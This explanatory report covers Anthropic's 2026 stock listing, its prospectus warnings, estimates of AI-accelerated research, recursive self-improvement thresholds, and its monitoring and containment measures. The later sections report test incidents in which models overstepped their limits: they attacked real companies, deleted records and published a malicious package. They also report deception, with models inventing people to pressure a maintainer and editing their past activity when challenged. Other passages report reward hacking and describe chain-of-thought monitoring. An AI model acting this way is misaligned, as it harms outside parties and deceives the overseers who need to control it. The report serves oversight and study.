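# Anthropic's oversight and internal controls around its November 2026 stock market listing

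## What did Anthropic announce, and in what order?

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 it held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. On November 30 its chief executive and co-founder, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing a limit on using the company's strongest models to build their successors, a delay to the next model, and more work on security. These are the best-known of Anthropic's recent safety measures, and Amodei announced them five weeks after the company made its prospectus public.

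### The listing

Anthropic began the formal process on June 1, 2026, by confidentially submitting a draft S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An S-1 is the registration statement, including a prospectus, that a company files before selling shares to the public. Submitting a draft confidentially lets a company go through the SEC's review before outsiders read the document, and the company can still decide not to go public. Anthropic (2026) described the submission as giving it the option to go public, depending on market conditions.

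The public version followed on October 26. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the price and the number of shares are still blank, and much of the page explains who will run the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which means that its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. The benefit Anthropic names is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. (On most other shareholder votes the seven co-founders, through a company they own together, hold 50.1%.)

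Investors could already find a little about slowing down in that filing. After a close reading, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would take in embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees), but would slow its progress in other ways only if the whole industry did the same. If he read it correctly, the waiting period that Amodei announced in November goes a little further than the October filing, because Anthropic is adopting it alone.

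Anthropic amended the S-1 on November 2, adding mostly financial information. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also added a passage about safety to the section on risks to investors. It wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models.

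The policy also comes with a public list of safety goals. One goal, set in February according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outside participants in its bug bounty. The company counts that goal as completed on October 6.

The amendment included a warning that a threshold was close. None of the changes Rijo lists first is a new security, monitoring or oversight measure, and he found the governance structure the same in substance as a week earlier.

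On November 18, the SEC declared the registration effective, which allowed the sale to go ahead, and Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share. The final prospectus came out with the pricing. In the pricing notice, Anthropic mentioned no new safety measure and referred to the final prospectus only as the document through which it was making the offer. It is therefore unclear from the notice whether the prospectus included a line on, for example, a postponed training run. The prospectus came out twelve days before the essay, so buyers in the offering may not have had the same information as the essay's readers.

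Published figures for the money raised differ because they describe different stages of the sale. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, the value of the 980 million shares in the offering at $83 each. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion before fees. On the same day, it closed a private sale of about $26.0 billion in non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The two sales totaled about $119.5 billion.

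The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, and Euronews reported that the company was on track for a $2 trillion valuation. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. According to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the shares fell below $83 in the week before Amodei published his essay and were at $98.85 in early trading on November 30, up about 8% on the day.

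### The essay of November 30

In September, before the public filing, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded at those companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. In October it agreed to outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Of the prominent parts of the programme, Anthropic had announced only the embedded evaluators before the listing.

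Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), first outlined a possible law on frontier models, those at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. It then listed what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the same direction. The proposed law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement and give the government ways to pace frontier development as a whole.

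Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and building better successors, which then do the same. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Amodei treats RSI as a matter of degree. He describes a range from mundane uses that AI companies have made of their models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to full RSI, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future, and that any company would be unwise to allow it.

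Anthropic's own measures, as they stood on November 30, were these:

- The waiting period is promised: for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.
- The delay to pre-training is under way: Anthropic has moved the first and largest stage of training for its next model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
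- The delay to internal deployment is done, at least in the sense that Amodei reported it in the past tense: Anthropic held back one frontier model from full use by its own staff and systems while it went on testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- The pause in releases appears to be under way: Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch harmful uses.
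- The security work is partly done and partly under way: Anthropic has tightened the protection of its models against theft, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, with more than 100 others now following.

The first item is the weakest commitment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company will adopt the wait "as an experiment". He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. The staff figures come from *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and the count of security issues comes from the Reuters report, but both originated with Amodei. Reuters doesn't break down the 18,000 issues by severity, so the count is evidence that people were looking hard, but not much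 evidence of how exposed the company had been.

Some coverage conflates two of these measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week hold on a model's public release and its use by employees. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, say the six weeks apply to training, as does Reuters. The passage Johnson quotes from Amodei about releases and internal use does not give a duration. More likely, the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to pre-train, and the holds on release and internal use apply to existing models.

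Amodei wrote that the training delay was proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He described the voluntary actions as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so when he announced them, they were management decisions that the company had not yet formalized.

A decision can also predate its announcement. Nolan reports that the dozens of staff moved "in recent months", which includes the period before the listing. The training run was due to start in November, so Anthropic may well have decided to postpone it before November 19. The press accounts do not give the date of that decision, which would help establish what investors should have known when they bought.

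### Two meanings of "internal controls"

The term "internal controls" would mean different things to a chief financial officer and a safety researcher at Anthropic.

In securities law, the phrase refers to accounts and disclosure. Internal control over financial reporting is the processes that make a company's accounts reliable. When Anthropic reports $895.4 billion in commitments, for example, someone has to make sure that the total includes every signed contract for computing power exactly once, and that the person who signed a contract is not the only one checking it. Disclosure controls are broader procedures that bring material information, financial or not, to the people who decide what a listed company must disclose.

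In AI safety, "controls" are restraints on a model, such as limits on its access and checks on its actions. Amodei used the word this way when he wrote that Anthropic had delayed a model's internal deployment while it "strengthened our monitoring and controls". "Safety measures" is a clearer name for these restraints.

A company can have sound financial controls and still fail to control its AI models. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, and they reached the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in how the models behaved. None of this involved a financial error,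 and an auditor could have found the company's books in perfect order that week. A laboratory could also monitor its models closely but book revenue in the wrong quarter.

An SEC review also doesn't settle the matter for either kind. The cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that the commission has not approved the securities or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The commission's November 18 declaration let Anthropic sell shares, but it was not a finding about how well the company contains its models.

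The two senses overlap in disclosure controls. Suppose a model gets into a customer's systems and does enough damage to matter to shareholders. The people who decide on disclosure can consider the event only if the company's monitoring catches it and somebody tells them. A gap in the safety measures therefore leaves a gap in what the company can disclose, even when every procedure on the legal side works as designed.

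## What did the IPO filing say about AI that builds its successors, and how near is it?

In an amendment to its S-1 on November 10, nine days before the listing, Anthropic told investors that it had reached a threshold in its own safety policy for research accelerated by AI. In the same passage two weeks earlier, the company had warned only that it might not notice such an acceleration in time. Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay nearly three weeks after the amendment.

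### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic's list of risks starts on page 26 of the S-1, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages of them. That is more than a quarter of the document, which is 338 pages long according to *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Nine of the risks concern safety, and six of those concern the AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behavior and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its successors.

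*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report from The Register, whose writer highlighted the filing's warnings that Anthropic's models could blackmail humans, resist shutdown or create "existential risks" to society. Mowshowitz thought the filing was too mild. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it mostly treats alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a filing can include severe warnings without discussing them at length.

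The passage on loss of control is less lurid than the one about blackmail, and more specific to RSI. Anthropic wrote that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", so that people would struggle to understand and control them. This could happen even if every model behaved well, if the work went faster than anyone could follow.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the paragraph on acceleration. On October 26 Anthropic wrote that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after the fact. On November 2 it added that this had happened to it before. It also wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On November 10 it removed the statement about current models and wrote that it had "made a determination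 that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

The November 2 version comes close to promising a limit on full RSI. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the amendment by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that Anthropic does not plan to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight and a sufficient understanding of the process, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was therefore considering a change to its RSP to keep people in control of frontier development. Investors could read about this limit before the listing, but only as an intention and a possible policy change.

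### Is "closing the loop" the business plan?

These passages can help test two conclusions that Mowshowitz drew from the October filing. The first is that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage of development, dated "20XX?". At that stage, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could build and train models themselves, and Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude. If Mowshowitz means the phrase in this sense, his reading overstates the amended filing, in which Anthropic disclaims any plan to do this without human oversight.

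A weaker version of his reading is more plausible. Anthropic earns its money from customers rather than from the loop. By 虎嗅网's figures, 83% of its 2025 revenue, about $3.8 billion, came from customers who pay by usage. But those customers can switch when a competitor has a better model, and Anthropic wrote in the filing that its use of AI systems "has already been accelerating our research and development". A company that believes this has a strong commercial reason to keep the loop going, with people supervising, for as long as its competitors do.

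Mowshowitz's second conclusion was that Anthropic would not slow its progress alone. The RSP gives this some support. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic did not make its intention to keep people in charge of frontier development depend on what other companies do, at least as IT之家 reports it. But that intention restricts how Anthropic builds models, not how fast it builds them. His conclusion about speed held up until the November essay.

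### How much weight a risk factor can bear

US securities rules require a company selling shares to describe the important factors that make the investment risky. Shareholders may sue if the company leaves out a risk that comes true, but a warning about something that never happens does the company almost no harm. Lawyers therefore write risk factors broadly, with "may" and "could" in most sentences, and include events that management thinks very unlikely.

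The words "existential risks" in a prospectus are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. They would probably be there whether Amodei put the chance at one in ten or one in ten thousand. His essays are a better guide, because he wasn't legally required to write them. A warning also doesn't show that a company has done anything about the risk.

IT之家 mentions another reason for doubt, which is that a prospectus is partly an advertisement. Telling investors that a product may soon be powerful enough to improve itself may help sell shares.

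Changes to the wording are more informative than the wording itself. A lawyer can add "we may not identify" an acceleration as a precaution, but somebody has to know of a case before writing that the company has failed to identify one in the past. Describing something that had already happened as only a possibility would also be risky, so the November 2 edit looks like a correction prompted by a fact. The advertising theory doesn't explain the edit well, since Anthropic was admitting that it had misjudged its own speed. The same reasoning applies to the change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" eight days later.

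### The June report and its code figures

Anthropic had published some evidence in a June report, before it submitted the public filing. The report uses recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the "full" sense and says that "we are not there yet" and that RSI is not inevitable. It does document a large change in who writes the code. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

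These figures are striking, but they measure only code. Research also requires someone to think of the experiment, wait for computing power to run it, and decide what the result means. When code takes less effort to write, people also write more of it for purposes they would once have skipped, such as a quick test of an idea they don't much believe in. One commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, said their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

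The discussion of Kwa's post also includes a calculation of how much faster coding can raise output. If research takes coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to fill half of a researcher's week, then cutting coding time to zero lets the researcher do twice as much of the other work. Output and the amount of code both double, but can't rise further. In general, the ceiling is one divided by the share of time that went to other work. An eightfold rise would therefore require that share to have been at most an eighth, which is hard to believe of a research laboratory.

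The assumption of fixed proportions must therefore be wrong. Engineers are using more code for each piece of research than they used to, either because code can replace other kinds of effort, which would mean research has sped up a lot, or because much of the code has little value, which would mean research has barely sped up. The eightfold figure is consistent with both explanations. Kwa tried to estimate from it how much researchers have sped up, and noted that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

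The 80% figure has a similar weakness. It records who typed the code, and doesn't reveal who decided that it was worth writing.

### METR's estimate

A better approach is to measure the models that come out of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this in a study published on November 5, based on access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Over eleven weeks from August 12, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

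The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| What METR estimated | Pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall judgment, from all the evidence | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
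| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |

"Twice as fast" therefore refers to the index's rate of increase. If the index used to rise by ten points a year, it rose by about twenty in the last year. This does not mean that Anthropic's researchers work twice as fast or that the models are twice as useful. METR also limits the claim to well-specified tasks, those with a clear right answer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it is unclear how well the result carries over to messier work, which includes much of AI research.

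Press accounts did not clearly separate the size of the acceleration from AI's share of it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) correctly reports that METR found both a doubling in the rate of model improvement and a large role for AI, but readers could easily conclude that AI caused the whole doubling. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this substantially uncertain. If the 80% is taken literally and the causes are assumed to simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI doing research, compared with twice the old rate with it. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

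The result for all developers casts more doubt on this finding than any other number in the table, because 1.4 is well below 1.9. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, some of the acceleration could come from an error in the baseline.

The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to support.

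The acceleration may instead reflect the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, and that the split between reasoning models and earlier ones best fitted the change. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The first ones appeared in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period, so the baseline may average a slow stretch with a fast one. Later progress would then look accelerated even if it had only continued at the fast rate. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI matters more now, but outsiders can't check its reasons.

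The reason is that Anthropic had the right to redact the study and did so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The index is the part METR could publish. The evaluators' overall estimate of about 2 rests on more than the table, so readers have to decide how far to trust people who saw the rest. The evaluators don't seem to have been looking for this result, which counts in their favor. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

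Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. The two findings concern different companies, so they don't contradict each other. But together with the lower figure for all developers, they make it harder to argue that any laboratory with a good coding model will automatically double its pace.

### From faster models to faster researchers

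If METR is right, the effect on the researchers themselves must be much larger than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains why in her essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency with which the algorithms use it, and researchers affect only the efficiency.

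On a logarithmic scale, growth from compute and growth from better algorithms add up. If compute contributes *c* per year and algorithms contribute *s*, the total is *c* + *s*. To double that total while *c* stays the same, *s* has to rise to *c* + 2*s*. That is three times the old rate of algorithmic progress if the two sources used to contribute equally, or two and a half times if algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

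Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, with progress proportional to the square root of each. Tripling progress with the same computing power then takes nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed rises over time. Her final estimate is about ten times the labor, as if each researcher did ten days of work every day.

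Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models, which fits her figure of ten surprisingly well. But staff reports deserve caution. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to questions of this kind. The square-root rule is also a convenient assumption. Cotra's general claim that a doubling at the level of models requires much more than a doubling at the level of people is more secure than the figure of ten.

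### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The version of the RSP in force since July sets out two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for its models. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate within one year. Anthropic says this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity, and by Cotra's reasoning it is much harder to reach.

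Anthropic measures a doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The doubling counts only if automated research, as opposed to more staff or more compute, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. It is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" all this, which turned out to matter in November.

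In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. The second route covers that possibility.

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its AI did not yet meet the second route. It wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

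No one can measure this quantity to within two percent, so "less than a factor of 2" was literally true but not very informative. METR suggested "roughly two" as a more informative wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

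In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on testing and risks published with the model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The S-1 amendment that came the next day contains a determination that sounds contradictory, but Zinner points out that both can be true because the card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company expects its research to go.

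There is a good argument for deciding based on expectations, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". If the company waited for the trend to become clear, any precaution would come too late for the work it was supposed to cover. But a forecast is hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among what the redactions prevented it from sharing.

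Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news and policy pages. The public could learn that the company had crossed one of its own lines only from the second amendment to its prospectus.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to monitor more closely by recording critical AI development activity and using AI to search for suspicious behavior by insiders, whether people or models. It also plans to do security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on the results for outside review. On November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

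### How far away is full RSI?

A company can meet this threshold and still be some distance from having a model that can build its successor alone. Amodei says in the November essay that AI cannot yet do this but may soon, which is consistent with the judgment in the Mythos 5.2 card.

Forecasts of when AI will build its successors vary, and they have shortened this year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. After METR's study, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

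The short forecasts depend on acceleration feeding on itself, with better models speeding up the researchers, who then produce better models sooner. Cotra thinks this is a reasonable default. But in her own model, faster labor is worth less and less if the computing power for experiments doesn't grow with it, which is the main reason the feedback might fail. An AI model that excels at well-specified tasks may also still be poor at choosing which experiment to run, and METR's index would barely reflect that. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic redacted its own analysis of the bottlenecks.

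## How did Anthropic watch and contain its own models before November?

Anthropic had several ways of watching and restraining its models when Amodei announced the November measures. In April 2026 it judged these controls good enough for the model it had but not for the models it expected to build next. In July it learned that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that nobody was monitoring as they ran.

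### What Anthropic admitted in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily itself and offered to only a few customers. The concern was that a model with wide access to Anthropic's systems might misuse that access, for example by altering the results of safety research or leaving hidden flaws in code. Harm would occur only if the model attempted this and wasn't stopped, so Anthropic estimated how likely the model was to try and how likely the company's monitoring and security were to stop it.

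Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, but it was also better at working around restrictions, and staff left it to work alone more often. Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors were dangerous in a model of this ability, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

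In August, Anthropic gave more detail about that spring's training problems. In February, it had thrown away three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results, after staff saw signs of reward hacking, or collecting the reward without doing the task. The company also found that in a fraction of its runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A model rewarded for what it writes there may learn to hide its real reasoning, and some of Anthropic's monitors rely on reading the chain of thought.

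### The break-ins during testing

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems.

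In every case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look.

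Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real.

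Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything, and until that week Anthropic hadn't either. In a follow-up letter, the Texas congressman Greg Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. He also complained that the company had not fully answered whether it could affirm that there were only three incidents.

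There were four incidents in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for a planned review by METR. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence that those records contain no further incidents of this type, but the scan wasn't designed to find misbehavior that never leaves the company's own network.

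### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, encountered a different problem with the same model. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was common in such tests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

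In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert.

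On July 28, three days after the behavior started, AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic leaving a test machine and shut everything down within an hour. AISI had general network monitoring, but nothing designed to watch this test as it ran. It also blamed its own task design. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and a persistent agent then looks for solutions that aren't permitted. That mistake can't be the full explanation, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

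Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs out of 141,006 across all the models it covered, and only one of the six involved Mythos 5. These rates are hard to compare. Casar's office noted that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and many of those runs may have given a model no reason to go online. The AISI figure comes from a small sample on one difficult challenge, but it is probably the better guide to what Mythos 5 does when it is stuck and the internet is available.

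### Was the test at fault, or the model?

On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told something false and had acted on it. By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The main evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the original transcript, changed what it could see, and watched whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of that evidence, without the preceding history, to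 fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It calls the other fault recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Resampling also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account, the research model's decision to stop, which had given Anthropic some comfort. When researchers reran that model, it kept attacking on most of the other attempts, so the original stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed, but it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

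Newer models do better than Mythos 5 but still perform poorly. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 30% figure may overstate the danger, because the newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But Anthropic had just concluded that such statements are poor evidence of what a model believes.

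In September, Anthropic judged that the incidents were serious but did not involve a new kind of misalignment. It argued in part that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. That was true of the four incidents it was discussing, but the argument did not cover the British tests, which Anthropic left for a separate assessment in October. In those tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The agent that edited its earlier activity when challenged was also in those tests.

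### What changed by August 31

Anthropic published a list of its changes on August 31. Some were responses to the incidents, but others dated from the spring, so the list slightly overstates how much the company did in a month.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so such a classifier would have had plenty of time to intervene. The company also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests into stronger isolation. Its review of recent internal evaluations found no model that had broken out of its isolated environment. The review did find configuration mistakes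 that models had used, though none had led to a compromise elsewhere. Anthropic was still fixing these mistakes at the end of August.

Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have rules to follow. The test environment has no internet access by default, and the firm must verify this before every evaluation. The firm must also confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is in scope, and monitor the run in real time. Checking that the task can be solved would have caught some of AISI's faulty prompts, and checking internet access would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents.

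The changes to training were harder to make. In April, well before the incidents, Anthropic froze its RL environments (the tasks and settings in which a model practices) for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems like broken tasks or chances for reward hacking, and reinstated them only after fixing them. After the incidents, it paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a version of the new classifier. Some of the environments were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

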